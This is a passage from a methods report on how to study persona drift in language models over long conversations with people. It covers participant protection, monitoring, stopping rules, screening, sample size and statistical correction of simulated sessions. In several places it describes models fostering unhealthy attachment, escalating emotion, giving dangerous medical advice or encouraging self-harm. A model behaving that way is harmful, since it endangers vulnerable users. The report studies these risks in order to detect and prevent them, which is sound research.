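A multi-session study should therefore plan its ending carefully. Participants should know the last day from the start, get a reminder in the final week, and have someone to contact afterwards. If the target model is publicly available, they could also keep using it. That would spare them the loss of the model, but a relationship that the study started would continue with no one monitoring it.

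The same trial gives a rough idea of how many people might develop an unhealthy pattern. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who liked the AI less as the month went on but felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. They found this in 23.0% of people, and expressed the effect of the experimental conditions as a "number needed to harm":

NNH = 1 / (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)

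Among every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a warm model, one more showed the pattern than among 11 who had policy conversations with a cold one (a number needed to harm, or NNH, of 11). At that rate, a month-long study of 30 people would produce two or three extra cases.

That number sounds worse than it is because the researchers classified people by the direction of the two trends, however slight, so someone whose sadness barely rose could count as a case. These were not clinical diagnoses. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month in only slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, and no worse than people who had just one conversation with the AI.

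Using an ordinary model doesn't remove the concern. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28. Attachment in the trial peaked at a strength of 0.5.

The warm versions also changed what people believed. After a month, participants who had used them rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious than participants who had used the cold versions, and about 5 points higher on actually being conscious. A drift study should address this in its debriefing, especially if the target model claimed to have feelings or to remember the participant fondly. The debriefing should also correct any bad advice the model gave, so someone has to read the transcript first.

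### Making the model safer changes the result

Protecting participants can get in the way of measuring drift. After finding in their pilot that the model had escalated the emotional content of some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues told it to avoid catastrophizing, projecting emotions onto the user, or "escalating the emotional register of the situation they describe." In a study of drift, the escalation they told the model to avoid might have been the main finding.

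The instruction also asked the model to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, which could shift the persona. A model that follows it will sound as calm or agitated as the user, so a judge would see a change of character that the researchers had requested.

A discrepancy in the prompts also complicates reuse of this study. Akbulut and colleagues write that they updated the instructions in all three groups, but in their published prompts, the line about escalation appears only for the two personalised groups. If they used those prompts, the missing line, rather than the lack of personalisation, could explain a more emotional model in the third group.

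Adding the same protective instruction to the live and the simulated sessions keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to the protected model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persona score falls by 23 points with simulated twins under the original instructions and by 9 points with the protective instruction added. With people, who talk only to the protected model, the score falls by 6 points. The twins therefore exaggerate the protected model's drift by 3 points. The researchers can't subtract 3 from 23 and conclude that people would have moved the original model by 20 points, because the protective instruction may restrain the model more with one kind of partner than with the other.

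Another approach is to leave the instructions alone and check each reply before the participant sees it. If the model writes something dangerous, the researchers save that reply for scoring and show the participant a safer one. This keeps a true record of the drift up to that point. The participant is then responding to something the model didn't write, so later turns belong in a separate analysis. The check also adds a delay, which should be the same length for every reply so that participants don't learn to read a longer delay as a warning.

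The second approach seems better for most drift studies, as long as the check is reliable. If it isn't, the team should change the model's instructions and accept that it is studying a different model.

### Someone who reads every message

The most closely supervised conversations of this kind took place in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder had unlimited access to it for four weeks. If Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Researchers also reviewed the conversations and were ready to step in, "possibly right away," if a patient was in danger or the software responded badly.

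MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that the trial's senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' agreement. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 260 messages per person, so he must have had well over 20,000 to read. MedPath notes that such supervision would be hard on a large scale.

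Staff in Heinz and colleagues' trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot's inappropriate responses 13 times, for example when it gave medical advice. Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, so there was roughly one safety intervention for every 40 hours of conversation. At that rate, the 30 two-hour sessions in the invented drift study (60 hours) would lead to one or two interventions. Members of an online panel should need fewer than people with a diagnosed disorder. But Therabot's developers had built it for therapy and tested it for years, while a drift study uses a model because its behavior is in doubt.

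The Therabot trial recorded fifteen interventions among 106 people, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants never used the button for reporting harm. Much of this difference must come from the participants and the topics, since the Therabot trial enrolled patients and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants talked about policy. Part of it may also arise because the Therabot researchers looked for problems themselves, while Kirk and colleagues' button left reporting to participants.

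Patients in the Therabot trial don't seem to have held back much, even though they knew that researchers were reading. They often started conversations themselves, and Jacobson told Dartmouth that people treated the software almost like a friend, which he had not expected. Nobody ran an unmonitored version for comparison, so patients might have said even more in private.

Use also rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Reading those messages the next morning would be soon enough to catch bad medical advice, but too late to help someone in immediate danger. A multi-session study therefore needs either staff at night or fixed opening hours. Fixed hours are much cheaper, but they exclude the late-night conversations that make the subject worrying.

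### When to stop a session

In the two-hour study, each turn adds about 200 words and takes three minutes. A monitor following three sessions at once must therefore read about 200 words a minute, which is close to an ordinary adult's reading speed. That leaves no time to think about a message or write to someone who needs help. Two sessions per monitor would be more realistic, though this would raise the monitoring cost from $1,080 to $1,620. An automatic filter that highlights worrying messages would still be useful.

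Monitors also need rules that the team has written down before the first session, because it is hard to judge a stranger's distress from a few typed lines while two conversations are running. The rules might look like this:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The participant asks to stop or presses the button | End the session without asking for a reason |
| The participant seems upset but wants to continue | Pause the chat; a staff member offers a break, another subject or an early finish |
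| The participant mentions wanting to die or to hurt someone | Pause the chat; a trained person takes over at once |
| The model encourages self-harm or gives dangerous advice | End the chat and correct the advice before the participant leaves |

The persona score is a poor basis for stopping a conversation because it doesn't measure harm. A model that talks like a ship's captain may score very low and be harmless, and a model can recommend a dangerous dose of medicine while sounding exactly like a helpful assistant. Stopping at a fixed score would also remove every conversation that fell below it from the later part of the drift curve.

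Even well-chosen stops will distort the drift curve, because the model's worst behavior is one reason for stopping. The researchers at least know why each conversation ended and have the reply that ended it. They can also restore the saved conversation and, without putting anyone at risk, have a simulated partner continue it. This shows how much further the model would have drifted with that partner, but not what the participant would have written next.

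Referral to a crisis service takes preparation when participants are at home. A team that recruits through an online panel may know only a participant's identification number, which isn't enough to send help. Before an intense session, the team should ask for a phone number, a location and perhaps the name of someone to call, and explain when it would use them. It also needs crisis lines for each country in the study. If participants prefer to stay anonymous, the team can do little more than display a helpline, so it should choose milder subjects.

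Ending a session early must not cost the participant money. When staff end a session for safety, the participant should receive the full payment, including any bonus for finishing. Otherwise people will learn to hide their distress. Someone who chooses to leave should keep at least what they have earned. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly advises that payment in clinical trials should build up as the trial goes on, with at most a small part reserved for those who finish.

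Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 for completing their four-week study, and 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled did so. A participant who began to feel worse in the third week would have had a strong reason to carry on until the payment. The researchers watched for extreme use and saw none, and they listed mental health resources in the consent form and after each survey. But no one can tell from hours of use whether a participant is staying only for the money.

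Akbulut and colleagues handled the end of participation well. They sent the debriefing to people who dropped out as well as those who finished, told everyone which version of the model they had used, and offered to delete their data. The one person who accepted had not completed all five sessions, and would not have received the offer if the study had debriefed only people who finished.

### Should vulnerable people take part?

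A trial of a mental health app may exclude anyone who has a current plan for suicide or has attempted it in the past year. A drift study has even less reason to admit these people, because it offers no treatment. Kirk and colleagues note that their results describe the general population, and that reports of mental health crises among chatbot users suggest vulnerable people can come to real harm.

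Fang and colleagues found that participants who had used companion chatbots before the study were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT by the end, and that those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier. These findings were exploratory and don't show that the conversations caused either outcome. A team might screen out both groups as a precaution, but it would then lose many of the people who already confide in chatbots, whose natural conversations are the most useful for studying drift.

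A study's average drift can hide the effect of excluding vulnerable participants. Suppose a model's persona score falls by 30 points with the most vulnerable 5% of users and by 10 points with everyone else (again, the numbers are invented). The average fall is 11 points with the vulnerable group included and 10 without it. A developer who read only the averages would conclude that exclusion had made little difference, when it had removed everyone for whom the drift was severe.

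Including people in acute danger in a small general study would hardly help, though. Among 30 participants there would be one or two, too few to learn anything from, and they would carry most of the risk. It makes more sense to exclude them, report the exact screening questions, and say that the results don't apply to them. Screening should be narrow. Loneliness and past depression are common, and neither is reason enough to turn someone away if staff are monitoring the session.

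Screening also fails sometimes. People may deny a recent crisis because they want the paid place, or because they don't want to tell a stranger about it. Paying everyone for the screening, even those it excludes, reduces the temptation to lie, but monitors should never assume that everyone in the session is safe.

A team that wants to know how models behave with vulnerable people should run a separate study with clinical staff. The Therabot trial is evidence that this is possible. Nearly three-quarters of the people with access to the chatbot were receiving no other treatment, and among those diagnosed with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. The prospect of such a benefit made the risk easier to justify. Before the trial, the developers had also found more than 90% of responses from earlier versions of Therabot consistent with good therapeutic practice. Patients talking to a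 general-purpose model that is under study because it may drift would have no similar prospect of benefit and no similar assurance about the quality of its responses.

A staged approach would bring the two kinds of study closer together. Researchers could start with short sessions and low-risk participants, read the transcripts, and lengthen the sessions or widen the entry rules only if the model behaved acceptably. If it gave dangerous advice to people who were coping well, researchers would not need to test it with more vulnerable people.

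### Cases that no ethics board should approve

No ethics board should allow researchers to test how a model without safeguards responds by leaving a suicidal person alone with it for two hours. Developers still need to know how it responds, so a person who is not at risk or a simulated partner has to write the messages instead.

An actor can play a person in crisis, stop at any moment and return to normal life. Role-play has its own problems of realism, but without it these conversations would have no human partner. Actors who regularly play patients know how to sustain a character for a long time. A team should let them write their own messages from a short description, because with a detailed script the study would mostly be testing the script.

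Actors also need protection, because spending two hours playing someone who wants to die, while the model's replies gradually come to support that wish, may be upsetting even when every word is invented. People paid to provoke harmful replies from AI systems face similar strain, often for many sessions in a row. The team should let actors refuse any character, particularly one close to their own history, and limit the number of such sessions per day. It should also pay them for time to prepare and to come out of the role.

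Clinicians know better than most actors how people in crisis talk, including what they leave out, and are likely to spot a dangerous reply at once. However, when they play a patient, they may give the model too many of the signs that a professional would look for. Their time is also expensive, and is probably better spent writing the character descriptions, training the monitors and judging the model's replies, while actors write most of the messages.

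Researchers can also use donated conversations. Some people who have been through a crisis with a chatbot may be willing to share the transcript once they are safe. Researchers can then give the target model the conversation up to a certain message and score its next reply. This is a fair test of one reply to a real person's words, but it can't test a longer exchange, because the person's next message responded to a different model's reply.

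Simulated partners can produce thousands of emotionally intense conversations without hurting anyone, so they are the sensible first step for any dangerous subject. They can reveal that a model encourages self-harm, and one clear case is enough for a developer to act on, even if the partner is unrealistic. They are much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a simulated patient that explains its suffering clearly from the first message may never create the situation in which the model fails.

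Researchers could compare the simulator with people on milder subjects, such as stress at work, and with actors on severe ones. If it produces about the same drift as each group, that is some reason to trust it. But nobody would have tested it against a person in crisis, and developers should not skip the safeguards for real patients because the results with simulated ones were good.

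## How much can a small number of sessions show?

A team that pays people for two-hour sessions and has someone read every message will probably have tens of participants rather than hundreds. How much the data can show depends mostly on the number of participants, even though each may write 40 or 60 messages.

### Sixty turns from one person

Turns from the same session resemble one another. A talkative person usually stays talkative, and a model that sounds like a close friend at turn 20 probably still does at turn 21. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0, every turn adds new information, but if it is 1, all the turns in a session have the same score, so any turns after the first add nothing.

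With *m* turns per person, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with the same number of independent turns. The factor is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose 20 people have 60 turns each and the intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0.3. The design effect is 18.7, so the 1,200 turns carry about as much information as 64 independent turns. An analysis that treated all 1,200 as independent would give a margin of error less than a quarter of the correct size.

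Longer sessions add little information. With 600 turns per person, the total would be equivalent to about 66 independent turns, and no session length could raise it above 67, because each person contributes at most 1/ρ independent turns. Forty people with 30 turns each also produce 1,200 turns, but these are equivalent to about 124 independent turns.

The formula assumes that any two turns in a session are equally alike. Neighboring turns are usually more alike than distant ones, so the result is only a rough guide.

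Nobody seems to have published ρ for persona scores in long human conversations, but the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues allows an estimate for a related measure. Participants rated their closeness to the model on a seven-point scale after each session. The published standard errors imply that ρ for these ratings was about 0.8, which would make the 4,960 ratings equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. Persona scores for single turns are probably noisier, so their ρ should be lower.

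Simulated conversations can cluster too. The 100 therapy-like conversations in the Assistant Axis study came from five user characters with 20 topics each. If conversations with the same character had an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 100 would provide about as much information as 34 independent conversations.

### More people or longer sessions?

To estimate how fast the persona drifts, researchers can fit a straight line through each person's checkpoint scores and average the slopes. The variance of one person's estimated slope is

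τ² + σ² / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across people, and σ is the standard deviation of a person's scores around their own line. The checkpoints are at times *t*, with average *t̄*. Dividing the variance by the number of people and taking the square root gives the standard error of the mean slope.

Suppose σ is 1, τ is 0.1, and 20 people have checkpoints one unit of time apart. With 10 checkpoints, the sum in the formula is 82.5 and the standard error is 0.033. With 20 checkpoints, the sum grows to 665 and the standard error falls to 0.024. With 40, the standard error falls only to 0.023. Even if every slope were measured perfectly, the standard error would still be 0.022, because the slopes differ from person to person.

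Adding checkpoints helps mainly when it makes the session longer. Fitting 19 checkpoints into the time of the original 10 would lower the standard error only from 0.033 to 0.029, even if the additional scores were independent.

The table compares four ways to spend 90 paid hours if the checkpoints are six minutes apart and each person also needs half an hour of paid time for the profile and debriefing.

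| Session length | Checkpoints | People | Standard error if τ = 0.1 | Standard error if τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 60 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 1.5 hours | 15 | 45 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 36 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

When the drift rate varies a lot from person to person (τ = 0.1), sessions of an hour and a half are best and four-hour sessions are worst. The longest sessions are best when the model drifts at nearly the same rate with everyone (τ = 0.02). At these costs, longer sessions are worth paying for until measurement error adds only a third to a half as much variance as the differences between people. After that, it is better to spend the money on recruiting more participants.

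A pilot with five people can estimate σ fairly well from their many checkpoints, but it has only five slopes from which to estimate τ. A team that is unsure should therefore favor more people over longer sessions. Studies of late drift are an exception, because the persona may weaken quickly and then level off, and no number of one-hour sessions can show what happens in the fourth hour.

The ratings from Akbulut and colleagues show how much people can differ. In a comparison group of about 330 people, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, with a standard error of 0.02. With 30 people, the standard error would have been about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval would have run from barely above zero to almost 0.3.

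The published variance of individual slopes is 0.12, so their standard deviation is 0.35, more than twice the average rise. The standard deviation would be about 0.26 if the 0.12 is relative to the residual variance, which fits the published standard errors better. Either way, if the slopes follow a bell curve, about three in ten people felt less close to the model as the days went on. A study with 30 participants would include about nine such people, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the average.

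### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose that the persona score falls 4 points further with a simulated partner than with 20 people, and that the 95% interval for this difference runs from −5 to 13. The difference is not significant, but the result is also consistent with the simulator exaggerating the drift by 13 points. If a nonsignificant difference counts as a pass, the simulator would be even more likely to pass in a smaller or noisier study, because the interval would be wider.

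An equivalence test assumes that results from simulated and live partners differ by at least a chosen equivalence margin, Δ, unless the data show otherwise. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one against a true difference of Δ or more and the other against a true difference of −Δ or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers treat the results as equivalent. This gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ.

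If the simulated group is so large that its average is practically exact, and there is no true difference, the number of people needed is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (*s* / Δ)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the result across people. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence when it is real. Both tests have to succeed, so each can fail only 10% of the time. A margin of half a standard deviation requires 35 people, and a margin of 0.3 standard deviations requires 96.

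These are favorable assumptions. The next table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Situation | People for a margin of 0.5 | People for a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large simulated group, no true difference | 35 | 96 |
| True difference of 0.1 standard deviations | 41 | 155 |
| Simulated group no larger than the human group | 69 | 191 |
| One twin per person, correlation of 0.1 between their results | 62 | 172 |

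The last row assumes that results vary as much among twins as among people. If the correlation were 0.5, then 35 or 96 pairs would be enough. All these numbers assume a known standard deviation, so a small study that has to estimate it needs a couple more people. They also assume that participants are independent and that the judge scores live and simulated conversations the same way.

Some studies are too small to pass. With 30 people, the 90% interval extends about 0.3 standard deviations to each side of the observed difference, so a team with a margin of 0.3 would fail even if the human and simulated averages agreed exactly. It is much better to find this out before recruiting anyone.

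### Who sets the margin?

A margin of "0.3 standard deviations" is also ambiguous, because a study has more than one standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample around a smallest effect of interest of 0.30. Average closeness was 0.062 points higher with the survey-based model than with the model given no information about the participant, a difference that was not significant. The published figures imply a 90% interval for this difference from about −0.16 to 0.28 points.

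Akbulut and colleagues express effects relative to the variation that remains within a person, which was a little under 0.8 points for closeness. On that basis, the upper end of the interval is about 0.36 standard deviations, outside a margin of 0.30. If effects are instead expressed relative to the variation between participants' average ratings, which was about 1.7 points, the upper end is 0.16, well inside the margin. Whether the ratings from these 992 people meet the margin therefore depends on which measure of variation is used.

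A margin in points avoids this problem and is easier to connect to a decision. If a developer plans to step in when the score falls by 10 points, someone can ask how large a simulator error would lead to the wrong decision. A team that only wants to rank topics can tolerate a larger error than one that wants to certify a product for people who confide in it.

Differences between groups of people provide another standard for judging a simulator. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, human groups matched one another at 97.9 out of 100 on the information in a message, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across the comparisons. On style, they matched at 87.4, with a standard deviation of 6.8. It would be unreasonable to require a simulator to match people's style more closely than other people do.

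But this yardstick becomes more lenient as measurement gets worse. If a judge's scores are so noisy that two groups of people differ by 12 points, a poor simulator will pass under a margin based on that gap. The gap is more useful as a warning that a margin is too strict than as a reason to loosen one.

The researchers who built the simulator have an interest in a wide margin, because it makes the check easier to pass, and passing saves them from paying for more live sessions. People who will rely on the result, such as a developer's safety staff or an outside reviewer, should help choose the margin. In studies of emotional conversations, people who use chatbots for such conversations should also help. The published report should explain the choice of margin in terms of what could go wrong.

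A simulator that passes the test may still differ from people in the next study. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use the term "heuristic validation" for cases where researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it, without statistical correction, in a related setting where they have no human data. The match doesn't guarantee that the model is free of systematic error in the new setting.

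Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues that covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A researcher who looked only at the successes would have thought the simulations much more reliable than they were.

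If a simulator passes a check against human conversations in a study of drift with Llama on workplace stress, that is weak evidence that it will work with another model on grief. Researchers could still use the simulator to choose which conversations to study next, which Hullman and colleagues also consider reasonable, but they would need human data to support a claim about how people affect the new model.

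### Correcting many simulated sessions with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human results to correct a large number of simulated ones, so researchers can use the simulated results without assuming they are accurate. Hullman and colleagues call the broader approach statistical calibration.

Suppose *n* people each have a live session and a simulated twin. The team also runs twins of *N* other people who have filled in a profile but never talked with the target model. The estimate of the average drift with people is

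estimate = *Ȳ* + λ(*F̄*ₙₑw − *F̄*ₚₐᵢᵣₑd)

where *Ȳ* is the average fall with the *n* people, *F̄*ₚₐᵢᵣₑd is the average fall with their own twins, and *F̄*ₙₑw is the average with the *N* additional twins. The number λ sets how much weight the simulations get.

In the invented two-hour study, the score fell by 12 points with 30 people and 23 points with their twins. Suppose that it falls by an average of 20 points with 600 additional twins. The fall was 3 points larger with the first 30 twins, which suggests that the 30 people happened to have profiles that go with more drift. With λ at 0.5, half of that difference is subtracted from the 12 points, so the estimate for people in general is 10.5 points.

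The simulator's exaggeration cancels out when the groups are compared, because if twins add 11 points on average, they add them in both groups. The calculation depends on whether the twins' results predict which people will produce more drift.

Statisticians have long used the same idea in computer simulation, where it is called control variates. To estimate an unknown average, they also measure a related quantity whose average they know, then correct the estimate based on how far the sample's average for that quantity is from the known one. Here, the average across the large set of twins is the nearly known one.

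Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much such a correction can save. Let *r* be the correlation between a person's result and their twin's. With the best choice of λ and a very large simulated group, the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*². The human sample is then as informative as a larger one of size

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

With 30 people, the effective sample size rises to 40 at *r* = 0.5 but only to 30.3 at *r* = 0.1. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the benefit of additional predictions levels off at about 10 to 20 for each human case. For 30 people, that means 300 to 600 additional twins, and running thousands more would add almost nothing.

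The precision of the estimate also depends on λ, the weight given to the twins' results. In the simplest version of the method, λ is always 1. If results vary equally among people and twins, this gives no gain at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.1 it makes the estimate worse, and 30 people with twins give less precision than 17 people without them. The best weight is approximately *r* multiplied by the people's standard deviation and divided by the twins', so a weak simulator should get little weight.

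### How large is *r* likely to be?

The closest evidence comes from surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted people's answers to 83 questions about opinions and health from facts such as age, education and occupation. They then used a much larger US census survey, which recorded the same facts but not the answers, to estimate the average answers more precisely.

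The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by only 2.6% to 2.8% on average, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.16. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by about 7% to 12% on average. Some questions were much easier to predict. GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's ratings of their own health correlated with the real answers at about 0.44, which would give a gain of roughly 24%.

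Drift could be harder to predict than health. An older person with little money is more likely to report poor health, but it is less obvious who will lead a model away from its assistant character. The weak agreement between PRISM-X participants and their own twins is also discouraging.

The correlation also has to be between changes in the persona. Suppose the model scores high on warmth from the first turn to the last with any person or twin who writes warmly. The scores for people and their twins will then correlate well at any single checkpoint, but the twins' scores may not predict which people the model will become warmer with. Chen and colleagues make the same point about before-and-after studies, where the correlation between changes can differ greatly from the correlation between single measurements.

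Thirty sessions are also close to the lower limit for the method. Chen and colleagues found their formulas least reliable below about 25 human cases, partly because researchers must estimate λ and the remaining variance from so few people. Wei and Zhu also warn that corrections based on very small samples can be unstable. A team could estimate λ in a pilot and use that value in the main study, so that the main results at least don't influence their own correction.

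Chen and colleagues leave repeated measurements and clustered data to future work, so a drift researcher can't enter 1,200 turns directly into their formulas. The researcher could instead reduce each session to one number, such as the fall between the first and last checkpoints, and then apply the formulas with people as the unit of analysis.

The two sets of twins must also represent the same population. Kirk and colleagues have almost the right data in PRISM-X. Each of the 530 people who returned from the original study has a twin, and another 970 filled in profiles for that study but didn't return. Returning participants may differ from the rest, so the twins' errors might not cancel. A new study could avoid this by collecting profiles from several hundred people and inviting a random 30 to the live sessions. Some would still decline or drop out, but the researchers would at least know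 whom they had invited.

Without such a correction, running more simulations can make the conclusions worse. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, a 2025 paper on survey simulation, proposes a way to choose how many simulated answers to use. The method compares real and simulated answers to a set of questions to find a number that still gives valid confidence intervals. That number can be read as how many human respondents the model is worth.

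In the invented study, the twins overstate the drift by 11 points. If their results have a standard deviation of 15 points, seven simulated sessions give a 95% interval of about ±11 points, which is just wide enough to include the human average when centered on the twins' average. With 600 sessions, the interval narrows to about ±1.2 points and excludes the human average. By this rough calculation, the uncorrected simulator is about as informative as seven people, however many sessions the researchers run.

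### What a few sessions do well

A small study is likely to find common problems. If a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of sessions, 30 independent sessions have a 96% chance of containing at least one case. For a problem that occurs in 5% of sessions, the chance is still 79%. In their pilot, Akbulut and colleagues found the model's emotional escalation without first estimating how often it happened.

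One clear case can show that something is possible, such as a model abandoning its assistant character with a paid participant. Researchers should check that the participant wrote the messages and that several raters agree about the change. They might also restart the saved conversation just before the change and generate the next reply 100 times. If the model changes in 60 of the 100 replies, the participant's conversation often produces the effect. If it changes in only one, the original reply was probably a rare accident, but it still shows that the change is possible.

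A few participants can reveal a large fault in a simulator. Suppose that 18 of 20 people leave out an important fact at first, while all 20 simulated users state it in their opening message. That difference is large enough to show, without a precise estimate, that the simulator makes the model's task easier. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly large fault when simulated customers rated the agent. GPT-5.1 overstated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the rating scale. Even a small group of people would probably have revealed that error.

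Researchers can then fix the simulator and run it again. They should test the new version with new participants, in case the changes only made it better at imitating the first 20. Four rounds with 15 new people each may improve a simulator more than one round with 60, although no group of 15 could show equivalence within a narrow margin.

Much of the value of a small study comes from reading the transcripts. A team with 30 sessions can read every one and notice if a score fell only because the participant had asked the model to play a part. In a study of 10,000 simulated conversations, researchers looking at the average score could easily mistake that role-play for drift.

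### Zero breakdowns in 30 sessions

Small studies are much worse at showing that something is rare. Suppose that nobody sees a serious breakdown, such as the model encouraging self-harm, in 30 sessions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 9.5%. The study therefore can't rule out a breakdown in almost one session in ten.

If no breakdowns occur in *n* sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the breakdown rate is about 3/*n*. A team needs 299 sessions without a breakdown to bring that limit down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. At two hours each, 2,995 sessions take nearly 6,000 hours of conversation. Even with a limit of 0.1%, a developer with a million users could still see up to a thousand breakdowns if each user had one such session.

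One breakdown in 30 sessions is an observed rate of 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The percentage adds very little when it is this uncertain, and the breakdown is important because of what the model did.

Counting turns instead of sessions doesn't solve the problem. Thirty sessions of 40 turns each contain 1,200 turns, and zero breakdowns would suggest an upper limit of 0.25% per turn if the turns were independent. Over a 40-turn session, that gives the same 9.5% limit as counting sessions. If breakdowns depend mainly on who is talking, the turns are not independent, and more turns with people who never trigger a breakdown add no information about people who would.

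The limit also doesn't cover anyone whom the screening excluded, even after 3,000 uneventful sessions.

Combining human and simulated data helps least when the outcome being measured is rare. Chen and colleagues applied their method to photographs of skin, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best image model rated a random melanoma image as riskier than a random harmless one 83% of the time, but its predictions reduced the number of expert diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. With so few positive cases, most of the images it ranked as risky were harmless, and the correlation between prediction and diagnosis was low.

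Looking for breakdowns on purpose is more productive. Researchers can run thousands of simulated conversations and identify what the simulated user wrote just before the model failed. They can then search the human transcripts for similar messages. If 3 of 30 people wrote one and the model happened to answer well, researchers can use the saved conversations to regenerate the model's replies to those messages hundreds of times and measure how often it fails.

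This separates how often people write such messages from how often the model then breaks down. Repeated sampling can measure the second rate precisely for the messages the researchers have. The estimate of the first still comes from only 30 people, and 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If the model breaks down after 5% of these messages, and no one sends more than one, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.3% of sessions. That range is far more useful than zero to 9.5%, but it covers only the kind of breakdown that the simulations found, and a person may still write something that no simulated partner wrote.
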